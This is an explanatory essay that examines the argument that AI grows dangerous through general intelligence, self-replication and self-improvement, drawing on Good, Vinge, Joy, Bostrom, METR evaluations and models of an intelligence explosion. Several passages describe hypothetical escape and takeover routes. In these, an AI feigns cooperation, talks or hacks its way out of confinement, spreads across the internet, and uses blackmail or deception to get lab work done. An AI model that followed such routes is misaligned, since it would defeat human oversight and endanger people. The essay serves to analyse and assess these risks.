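# The argument that AI becomes dangerous in three stages: general intelligence, self-replication, self-improvement

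## The three stages and what the argument claims

The three-stage argument is a common account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous. In its everyday form, the argument begins with engineers building a machine that has general intelligence, meaning it can attempt almost any task and try another plan when one fails. The machine then learns to copy itself, and the copies spread to computers that its makers do not control. After that, it starts to improve itself, with each version building a more capable one until people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

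The third stage, self-improvement, reached a wide public in June 2026 through *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Scientific American reported the company's view that AI able to design its own successors could raise the risk of people losing control. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported the possibility of each version of Claude building the next without human involvement. The second stage, self-replication, appears in textbook form in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), which describes a system that copies itself across the world's computers and keeps improving as it spreads.

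Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is this:

1. Developers will build an AI system with general intelligence.
2. A system with general intelligence will come to copy itself onto computers that nobody gave it.
3. A system that copies itself will come to improve itself, and each gain will help to produce the next.
4. A system that improves itself in this way will outgrow every means people have of correcting it or stopping it.

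Conclusion: AI will escape human control, and it will get there by way of general intelligence, self-replication and self-improvement, in that order.

The order of the stages depends on premises 2 and 3. Without them, the argument still claims that capable AI might escape control, which could happen by some other route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in a chain like this needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not support the whole path. The probability of the full route is the probability of the first step, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For example, if four steps each had a probability of 80 per cent given the steps before them, the full route would have a probability of about 41 per cent. That figure covers only one route to disaster, and there may be others.

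The words "will come to" in premises 2 and 3 also claim more than ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so. A system that could copy itself would not meet all three if it showed no tendency to do so or had no network connection.

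Definitions of losing control also vary. For Bengio and colleagues, control is lost when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a weaker criterion, that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It also reports three grades of loss of control, based on how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" is low on both counts, and "bounded" loss of control is severe but easier to interrupt than "strict" loss of control. The strict kind, which is where the three-stage argument ends, is severe and persistent.

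### Weights, agents and open-weight models

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network performs well. The trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, so anyone who copies the file has a copy of the model.

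A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The software that connects them is called scaffolding.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and once people have downloaded them, nobody can recall all the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Open-weight models matter for premise 2 because an agent that runs on one does not have to steal its own weights, which are already on the internet.

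### The three capabilities

General intelligence, or adaptivity, is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and to change approach when a plan fails. Narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess, lacks this ability. Governments and companies use the term "general-purpose AI", which covers only the range of tasks a system can handle. Such a system can write poems and tax advice and still keep repeating a command that fails.

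Self-replication means that a system makes a working copy of itself by its own actions. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a study from Fudan University, requires the AI system itself to end up running on the target machine. The paper contrasts this with a task that Anthropic set its models, which was to write a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) that uses a language model and steals access keys as it goes. Such a worm can copy itself to new machines while the model it calls stays where it is.

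A broader term often stands in for self-replication. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wrote for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" by four abilities:

- making money, by freelance work or by crime;
- using money or other resources to get more computing power;
- installing its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and making improvements to itself;
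- recognising that a strategy has failed and adopting another.

The list deliberately leaves out escape from the developer, because thieves might leak the weights, and the question would then be what the system could do once outside. But the list mixes the stages. Its last item, adaptivity, is half of the definition of general intelligence, and its third includes self-improvement. If the list is used to define stage two, part of the order follows from the definition, since a system must become adaptive before it reaches that stage or at the same time.

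Self-improvement means that a system raises its own ability or its successor's. The term is now used very loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds it applied to models that redraft an answer before giving it, models that train on data they produced, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that conduct AI research. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, in which each gain helps produce the next. The system must take part in modifying itself, keep the modification, and use the revised version for both later work and later improvement. A model that redrafts one answer but retains no change from doing so fails this test.

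### Who does the copying, and who does the improving

By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. One running copy of a model could not serve that many people, so companies run many copies of the same model at once. This is not self-replication, because the company decides how many copies to start, provides the machines and can shut them down. Even a million copies run this way are not evidence that the model could make a single copy without help.

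Some cases fall in between. One task that Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents was to install the open-weight model GPT-J on a rented server, using an account the researchers supplied. If the model had been the agent's own, the agent would have performed the steps of replication, but a person would have chosen the goal and paid the bill. Such a test can show that a system is able to copy itself on request, but premise 2 also requires that it would do so unasked.

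It is harder to tell whether an AI is improving itself or being improved by its developers. Anthropic describes handing over coding work gradually. People first wrote all the code, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and now let agents run code and delegate to other agents. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, but people still chose which problems mattered and which results to trust. Part of this work can be described as the company improving Claude, and part as Claude improving itself. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest keeping three claims apart: that AI assists research, that better AI in turn makes the assistance better, and that the process can run with little human direction. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two.

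*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI contributes to the research that produces better AI. The improvement may come from better code and designs, better data, or many agents dividing up the work. In this technical version, the self-improving system may be a whole research organisation, including people, whose models never leave the data centre, whereas the everyday version is about one runaway machine rewriting itself.

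### How much copying counts as replication

Each of the three capabilities comes in degrees, and copying shows this most plainly.

| Degree of copying | What the system has to do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a file | Duplicate the file of weights | Permission to read the file, and storage space |
| Starting a working copy on a machine it already has | Install the software, load the weights, check that the copy responds | Enough memory and suitable chips |
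| Obtaining a new machine | Rent a computer or break into one, then move the weights there | Payment, identity checks, security |
| Surviving there for months | Pay the bills, restart after crashes, move when a provider closes the account | Providers and authorities who are looking for it |

The word "replicated" applies to every row. Any backup program can do what the first row describes, given permission, and people don't consider backup programs dangerous. Losing control of an AI would require the last row, or something near it, because a copy that shuts down when its first bill goes unpaid poses little threat. Success in one row is weak evidence of success in the next because the obstacles change from technical to commercial, and then to people actively trying to remove the copy. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described a model that had copied what it was told were its own weights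 to a new server in a laboratory, but models still could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting computers.

*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) divides self-improvement itself into levels, starting with an agent that follows a fixed procedure. At the second level, the agent revises the procedure in the middle of a task. At the third, experience changes the agent itself: a fixed updating rule U₀ turns the agent Aₖ into Aₖ₊₁, and the gain carries over to later tasks. At the top level, the rule changes too, so Uₖ₋₁ becomes Uₖ, which then produces the next agent. Only this level counts as recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a similar distinction that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew in 2015. "Weak" recursive self-improvement works within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, whereas the "strong" form improves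 the ability to improve. According to the same paper, no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong form as of July 2026.

One rough gauge of general intelligence is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic reports a time horizon on software tasks of about four minutes for its best-known model of March 2024 and 12 hours for a model two years later. The gauge reflects how long a task a model can handle in one field more than the range of fields it can handle, and no particular number of hours marks the point where general intelligence begins.

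### Four meanings of "in that order"

The claim that the stages come in order can mean any of four things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

On the strictest reading, each stage requires the one before it, so a system could not copy itself without general intelligence and could not improve itself without first being able to copy itself. One clear counterexample would refute this claim. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) offers a candidate, an experiment that began with random programs on a grid. The set-up supplied mutation and let programs that solved small algebra problems interact more often, but it never copied a program. Over a million rounds, programs appeared that copied themselves and solved the problems, and the two abilities developed together. Nothing in the grid had general intelligence. A defender can fairly answer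 that copying a few bytes in a sheltered grid is very different from moving a huge model across guarded networks. But this answer narrows the claim to "the hardest degree of replication requires general intelligence", which needs its own evidence.

The three-stage claim might be only about timing, meaning that each capability appears after the one before, whatever the reason. A dated record in which self-improvement arrives before self-replication, or self-replication before general intelligence, would count against it. The choice of threshold for each capability can easily bias this test, even by accident. If redrafting an answer counts as self-improvement but self-replication requires surviving for months, self-improvement comes first. If self-improvement has to be strongly recursive but duplicating a file counts as self-replication, the order reverses. A fair test has to set the thresholds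 before looking at the dates. If each stage depends on the one before, the stages must appear in that order, at least while systems keep the abilities they have gained. The order doesn't prove dependence, though, because one capability can regularly follow another without needing it.

The argument can also be read as claiming that each stage causes the next. Grey and Segerie note that a system which writes better code might also write code to replicate itself. Kinniment and colleagues describe how a large population of copies could spend money on faster computation, fine-tune themselves (that is, train themselves further) and perhaps train more advanced successors. Two kinds of observation would count against the causal claim. Systems might have the earlier capability for a long time, along with the means and opportunity to develop the later one, and never do so. Or the later capability might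 have another source. Programming skill, for instance, could improve both copying and self-improvement, so the two would rise together although neither caused the other. Researchers could test for this by blocking one of them. If AI systems that cannot copy themselves still get better at AI research, copying was not the cause.

The last meaning is that serious danger begins only at the third stage. This fits an older view of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how the founding literature treated loss of control mainly as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not, while later work treats it as a matter of degree. Grave harm from a system that had not improved itself, or from one that had never copied itself, would count against this meaning. Kinniment and colleagues give a hypothetical case at stage two, in which a large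 population of copies runs ransomware and blackmail, crimes that don't require great intelligence if there are enough copies. Sienicki and Sienicki go further and point out that a system can be under inadequate control without any acceleration. This meaning also matters most in practice, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to hold off on strict safeguards until AI begins to improve itself. People who reject it may well be more worried than the argument's supporters, since they think serious danger can start earlier.

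## Written statements of the argument

Writers have described parts of the three-stage argument since 1965, but none of the main texts presents general intelligence, self-replication and self-improvement as three separate stages in that order. Some writers leave out self-replication and go straight from intelligence to self-improvement. Others fear self-replication most and say little about intelligence. The most detailed scenario, from 2014, includes all three capabilities but puts self-improvement before self-replication. A lesser-known book, talk or video may well state the full argument.

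These texts are evidence of what people believed and which ideas others repeated, but not of how the capabilities arise, because the authors were mostly reasoning about machines that nobody had built. Agreement among them would prove little, since several later authors drew on earlier ones. Their disagreement about the order is a little more informative, because it shows that people who took the danger seriously did not all find the same order natural.

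### Intelligence first, then better machines

In the earliest text, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

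Good's argument includes the first and third stages but not self-replication. Each machine designs a better one, so the first machine never has to copy itself. Good also starts from a much more capable machine than the three-stage argument does. A machine that can attempt almost any task might still be mediocre at designing machines, in which case the explosion would not start.

According to Gizmodo, Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He mentioned the danger only as a condition, writing that the machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

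Later writers gave the danger more weight. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for an institute that aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They credit Good with proposing that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. This differs slightly from Good's original proposal, in which one machine designs another.

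Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote about the idea in the magazine Omni in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls that piece his first "in-print fling at the Singularity". The passage quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction describes only one stage, in which people will soon create intelligences greater than their own and the world will then pass beyond human understanding.

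Ten years later, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) added a second step. Vinge argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities in less and less time. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, which for Vinge included the possible extinction of humanity.

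Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, any of which could be his first step: computers, computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. In the last three, human minds are part of the result, so the first step doesn't have to be a thinking machine.

The essay mentions copying only when it describes the world afterwards, in which minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves. In Vinge's account of escape, a machine would need speed and keepers who listened to it, but would not need to copy itself. He asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner in a house whose masters think a million times more slowly. He argues that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

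### Copying enters the argument

In 1995, Wired quoted Robert Epstein's early description of intelligent software that multiplies. In the passage Elon University reproduces, Epstein expects the creators of a true AI program to clone it for protection. He predicts that copies will soon turn up in many places because the program has commercial value. Then somebody slightly adapts a copy, and on a faster network it becomes "trivially easy" for the program to multiply itself a millionfold.

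This is the first stage followed by the second, with no self-improvement. People make the early copies, and a person makes the change that sets the program loose. Epstein didn't treat the outcome as a disaster. He expected some difficulties but thought people would also gain a lot, and he suggested that they start learning to live with it.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) focuses on the danger of self-replication. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about robots, genetically engineered organisms and molecular-scale machines called "nanobots". He wrote that all three can make more of themselves, whereas a bomb blows up only once.

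Two of Joy's three examples need no general intelligence. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's description of artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. Specialists called this the "gray goo problem", and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it. In that scenario, self-replication is catastrophic even without general intelligence or self-improvement.

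Joy feared replicators that could do damage in the physical world. He was much less worried about copying between computers, which is the kind of replication that matters in the three-stage argument. He had worked on computer networks for much of the previous 25 years, and he wrote that replication there could be a nuisance but at worst disabled a machine or took down a network or service.

One passage comes close to the full three-stage argument. Joy thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that from there it was "only a small step" to a robot species, meaning an intelligent robot that can make "evolved copies of itself". Joy puts intelligence first but combines copying and improvement in one step. He does not explain why that step is small, and "evolved" could mean either that the robot designs the improvements or that they come about by variation and selection.

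The same essay also describes routes to disaster without the second and third stages. Joy quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is so complex that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without the machines seizing power or anyone deliberately handing it over. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in the reasoning. He also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot industries competing for matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

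### Bostrom puts self-improvement before spreading

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most detailed of these accounts. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a possible AI takeover in four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first, programmers do most of the work.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers, and an intelligence explosion follows. The AI acquires whatever other skills it lacks, such as strategy, persuasion and hacking.
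3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan and may pretend to be cooperative. If it is on an isolated computer, it talks its way out or hacks its way out. It may then spread over the internet.
4. **Overt implementation.** The AI is now strong enough to do without secrecy and pursues its goals openly, perhaps after killing everyone who could oppose it.

Bostrom reverses the last two stages of the three-stage argument, putting self-improvement before escape. He argues that escape takes skill at persuasion or hacking, and an AI without those skills might first have to raise its own intelligence to get them.

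The first stage, general intelligence, may also come later in the sequence. Bostrom does not require the seed AI to be good at everything, since an AI that is very good at AI research could use that ability to gain the others. On this reading, self-improvement begins before the system has broad ability and produces that ability.

The third phase partly follows the usual order. Bostrom writes that spreading over the internet may give the AI more hardware and knowledge, which would increase its intelligence further. Spreading can therefore lead to improvement, as the three-stage argument claims, but the AI is already "strongly superintelligent" by then because its intelligence explosion happened before it spread.

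It's also unclear whether the spreading counts as self-replication, because Bostrom's scenario doesn't specify whether the AI puts full copies of itself on other computers or uses those computers as extra hardware for one system. He uses the term "self-replicating" for weapons that the AI might build with biotechnology or nanotechnology. Later in the chapter he discusses von Neumann probes, spacecraft that the AI could build and that would copy themselves using material from asteroids and planets.

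One scenario in the chapter, which Bostrom takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, does not involve copying the AI, which can stay on a single computer throughout. The AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, then emails orders for DNA to commercial laboratories. It gets someone to mix the vials that arrive, through payment, blackmail or deception. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones.

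Bostrom warned readers not to fixate on the details of the four phases, which he called unknowable and "intended for illustration only", and he deferred to his next chapter the question of why an AI would want power. He also wrote that an AI with a talent for strategy could become superintelligent another way, by arranging to become the project that human researchers work hardest to improve. In *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter that describes the four phases, the AI escapes from human control only "if need be".

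In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger built a longer timeline from the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Today's narrow systems are followed by a seed AI at roughly human level, which begins to improve itself with its creators' help. It then turns against them, is confined for a time, and escapes onto the internet, where it hides until it is strong enough to take over. Self-improvement again comes before spreading. Turchin and Denkenberger add that some of these steps could be skipped.

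Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a danger that needs only the second stage, self-replication. A computer virus with some narrow AI could adapt itself to many kinds of hardware and write emails that trick people into installing it. It would have nothing like general intelligence and could not improve itself, but they think it could cause a global catastrophe if it reached enough dangerous machines, or a few very powerful ones, such as the systems that control nuclear weapons.

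### Hawking, Ngo and Schmidt

In 2017, the physicist Stephen Hawking told Wired that, since people design computer viruses, someone will design AI that "improves and replicates itself" (Sulleyman, 2017, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'*). He called this a new form of life that would outperform humans. Hawking mentioned two of the three stages, self-improvement and self-replication, but did not say which comes first. In his account, a human designer deliberately gives the AI both abilities, whereas in the three-stage argument one ability leads to the next.

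Journalists changed Hawking's statement when they reported it. Sulleyman quotes the sentence in full, but his own summary, that AI will keep improving itself until it is superior to people, leaves out the copying. Galeon, in *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity*, suggests that Hawking was referring to AI that thinks as well as people or better, and connects the remark with the singularity. Together, the two articles contain all three stages, although Hawking's sentence names only two. Sulleyman also repeats a 2015 warning in which Hawking said the real risk was a very competent AI whose goals differ from ours. That warning does not include copying or self-improvement.

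Richard Ngo comes closer than Hawking to stating the full argument. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and considers how it might lead to superintelligence. He discusses the duplication and cooperation of many AGIs, cultural learning (AIs learning from one another), and recursive improvement, in which AIs improve the process that trains them. Apart from cultural learning, these topics follow the order of the three-stage argument.

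Ngo puts general intelligence first but doesn't order the three items on his list. He describes them as features that contribute little to AI progress now but will contribute once human-level AGI exists, so they could begin in any order or all at once. If he had to choose, he would expect AIs to gain more from data, computing power and better algorithms, but he concentrated on the three on his list because people had discussed them less. The duplication he describes doesn't require an AI to escape, since a developer could start every copy.

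Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has described the point at which AI becomes dangerous in different ways. In a 2024 interview, Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, he considered a future in which AI agents work together and develop their own language, so that people no longer understand what they are doing. He treated this as the limit and raised the question of unplugging them. He mentioned recursive self-improvement separately, as a long-term threat. He also predicted that a few extremely powerful computers would be kept on army bases, behind barbed wire and machine guns, which would make them dangerous enough to guard even though they had not spread.

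In December 2024, Schmidt told ABC News that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). This fits the version of the three-stage argument in which serious danger begins at the third stage, but Schmidt did not mention self-replication.

In March 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). He then described what he calls the San Francisco Consensus, a view he says everyone he knows in that city holds. In this scenario, a company with a thousand human AI researchers switches on an AI agent that can do the same work, and runs as many copies as its electricity supply allows, perhaps a million. Progress then speeds up sharply and leads to superintelligence, which believers expect within two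 to three years.

In the San Francisco scenario, as in the three-stage argument, a capable system comes first, then many copies, then rapid improvement. But the company makes the copies, so this is not self-replication, and the scenario does not require the agents to leave the company's computers.

### The orders compared

| Text | General intelligence | Self-replication | Self-improvement | Order |
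|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Yes, far above human level | No | Yes, by designing better machines | Intelligence, then improvement |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes, above human level | Only as a feature of later minds | Yes | Intelligence, then improvement |
| Joy, 2000 | Only in the robot example | Yes, the main danger | Briefly, as "evolved copies" | Intelligence, then copying and improvement together |
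| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, perhaps gained through self-improvement | Possibly, as spreading over the internet | Yes | Improvement, then spreading |
| Hawking, 2017 | Not as a separate stage | Yes | Yes | None, though he names improvement first |
| Ngo, 2020 | Yes | Duplication, with no escape needed | Yes | Intelligence first, no order among the rest |
| Schmidt, December 2024 | Not as a separate stage | No | Yes, the point for considering unplugging | None |
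| Schmidt, March 2026, on the San Francisco Consensus | Yes, at least for AI research | No, the company makes the copies | Yes | Ability, copying by the company, then improvement |

Most of these authors who treat intelligence as a separate stage put it before copying and self-improvement, though Bostrom's seed AI may be an exception. This agreement is partly a matter of definition, because Good and Vinge start from a machine or mind that already surpasses people.

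The step from copying to self-improvement, in premise 3, has the least support. Good and Vinge reach self-improvement without any copying. Joy combines the two without explaining the connection. Bostrom explains how spreading could help an AI improve, but his AI has already improved itself enormously before it spreads. The plainest mechanism is in the San Francisco scenario, where a million AI researchers could make faster progress than a thousand human ones. But this would also be true if the company had started every copy itself, so it gives no reason to expect self-replication to come first.

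## Theory: whether each capability requires the one before

On the strictest reading of the three-stage argument, a machine must have general intelligence before it can copy itself, and must be able to copy itself before it can improve itself. The first claim is easier to check, because the theory of self-copying machines is older than the field of AI. The mathematician John von Neumann presented the theory in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, and Arthur Burks edited the lectures into a book after von Neumann's death.

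### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, began with two observations that seem contradictory. Living things reproduce, and some of their descendants have become far more complicated than their ancestors. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus rules for assembling it. By that reasoning, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last.

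To get round this, von Neumann imagined a large container in which simple parts float about in unlimited numbers. He needed only about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, elements that make or break connections, and switches that perform logic. A machine floating among them catches parts and assembles them. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains, the design has four components, which are:

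- a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions;
- a controller, which sets the other two to work;
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller.

The controller first passes the description to the constructor, which follows it to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then passes the same description to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark without acting on it. Finally, the controller places the duplicate in the new machine and releases the machine. The new machine has all four components and can repeat the process.

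The design works because the machine both follows the description to build its offspring and copies the description into them. If it only followed the description, its offspring would have no description of their own and could not reproduce. If the description had to describe itself, it would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Copying avoids this problem because the copier does not have to interpret the description. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they read and duplicate.

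None of this requires general intelligence. The machine can only build what it has a description of, and it cannot take on an unfamiliar task or make a new plan when one fails.

Von Neumann thought that self-copying needed a minimum of what he called "complication", by which he meant how involved a machine's purposeful operations are. A machine below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts but had no good estimate. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved that such a threshold exists in a formal model.

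A machine needs some ability before it can copy itself, as a defender of the three-stage argument could point out, but the ability to build from instructions is far narrower than general intelligence. This ability also doesn't separate self-replication from self-improvement. A constructor that can build whatever it has a description of will produce a copy of itself if given its own description, and a better machine if given a description of one. It still needs a source of better descriptions. A designer could supply them, or they could arise from chance errors in copying, with the more successful versions spreading.

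According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted self-copying machines that could also perform any useful task, and whose tasks could become more complex as the machines evolved. He therefore gave them a constructor that could build a wide range of things. Such a constructor is "absurdly overkill" for self-replication alone, according to a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

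### Simpler copiers, and what they leave out

A program that prints its own text shows how little is necessary. This one, in the programming language Python, is 31 characters long:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The text between the quotation marks is the description. The final command uses this text as a template and also inserts it, unchanged, into the template's gap. The output is the program's own code. This copy would run if someone fed it back to the computer, but the program does not start it.

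In 1984, the computer scientist Christopher Langton designed a pattern that makes working copies of itself. It runs in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. Langton's loop starts as 86 cells forming a small square ring with an arm. Signals travel round the ring. When a signal reaches the base of the arm, one copy continues round the ring and another travels down the arm. At the tip, the signals make the arm grow longer or turn left. Once the arm has formed four sides, it closes into a second ring, which already contains its own signals and separates from the first. Copying takes 151 steps.

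Langton's loop uses its signals the way von Neumann's machine uses its description, copying them at the base of the arm and following them as instructions at the tip. But it can build only more loops. It replicates without any general ability, so self-replication as such does not require general intelligence.

These examples all depend on a sheltered environment. Von Neumann assumed plentiful parts and what he called a "reasonable" milieu. Langton's loops need empty space, and those in the middle of a colony stop reproducing because they have no room to extend an arm. A large AI model trying to spread across the internet would need powerful chips, and some of the chips' owners would try to remove it.

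In such conditions, something like general intelligence may matter. Von Neumann suggested that organisms survive frequent errors because they are very flexible and can monitor and reorganise themselves. General intelligence includes a similar adaptability. A program with one fixed method of spreading fails once defenders block that method, unless it has already spread too widely for them to catch up.

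Copying therefore does not require general intelligence, although surviving for long against determined opponents might. But bacteria survive in hostile surroundings through numbers and variation, and computer worms with a few narrow skills have spread across real networks. An AI might likewise survive without general intelligence if it had several specific skills, such as breaking into computers and paying for servers.

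### Self-improvement without copying

The other half of the strict claim is that self-improvement requires self-replication. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on each machine's skill at designing the next, so it works equally well if only one machine exists at a time. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) still describes recursive self-improvement in much the same terms, with no copying step.

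*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists three conditions for an AI to start improving itself. The AI must have a model of itself, be able to read and rewrite its own code, and conclude that its goal calls for self-improvement. The conditions do not include the AI copying itself to other computers.

Self-improvement may not require general intelligence either. Turchin argues that dangerous self-improvement could begin in a system that is good at writing code and poor at most other things. His example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own problem-solving rules. Turchin considers such systems especially dangerous because they would be unable to understand people or their goals.

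One technical reason to think that self-improvement involves copying is that a program may crash if it edits the code it is running. Turchin therefore expects an AI to edit a copy of itself, start that copy and switch itself off if the result is satisfactory. He calls this the "parent and child" problem because the parent has to keep control of the child while testing it.

If he is right, a self-improving AI would need to make a working copy on a machine it already has. The second stage of the argument requires much more, because the AI must spread to computers that nobody gave it. Developers already keep saved versions of a model while they train a new one, so an AI doing research for a company could edit a copy without leaving the company's computers.

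### When improvement speeds up

Even if an AI can improve itself, progress may slow down instead of accelerating, depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden measure this with *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. "Software" here covers everything that makes AI better except additional computing power. Its quality roughly doubles when a developer can run twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips, or when the AI's abilities improve by an equally useful amount.

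In its simplest form, the relationship is:

software quality = (cumulative research effort)^*r*

To double software quality, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, the researchers also become twice as productive with every doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra productivity gives the time each doubling takes compared with the last:

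2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is 1.2, this comes to about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the previous one. When *r* is 0.7, it comes to about 1.35, and each doubling takes 35 per cent longer. The dividing line is *r* = 1. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
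|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 19.7 months | 87 months | 321 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, which takes just over three years if *r* is 1.2 and almost 27 years if *r* is 0.7.

In Davidson and Houlden's full model, the dividing line is still at *r* = 1, but crossing it makes much less difference. The model multiplies the exponent by a second number, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way and because research needs experiments as well as thought. At their central estimate of 0.3 for this number, the factors 0.89 and 1.35 become 0.97 and 1.09, and ten doublings take about 52 months in the first case and 93 in the second.

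Their central estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a chance of about 60 per cent that progress accelerates at first. They started from 1.4, a figure for computer vision software, and made several large adjustments that raised the estimate to 4 before lowering it to 1.2. They acknowledge that guesswork strongly influences the results.

The model also includes a limit on how good software can become, and *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit, measured in doublings. Progress would therefore accelerate at first and then slow down.

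Self-replication does not appear in these equations. The developer runs the AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, and better software allows more of them to run. To the extent that copies matter, improvement produces them, which is the opposite of premise 3.

### Diminishing returns and scarce chips

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that such growth could last. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad argues that research slows because the easy discoveries have already been made, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem.

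His most relevant example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of the industry's research fell by a factor of 18, but the industry kept up the doubling by spending far more on research.

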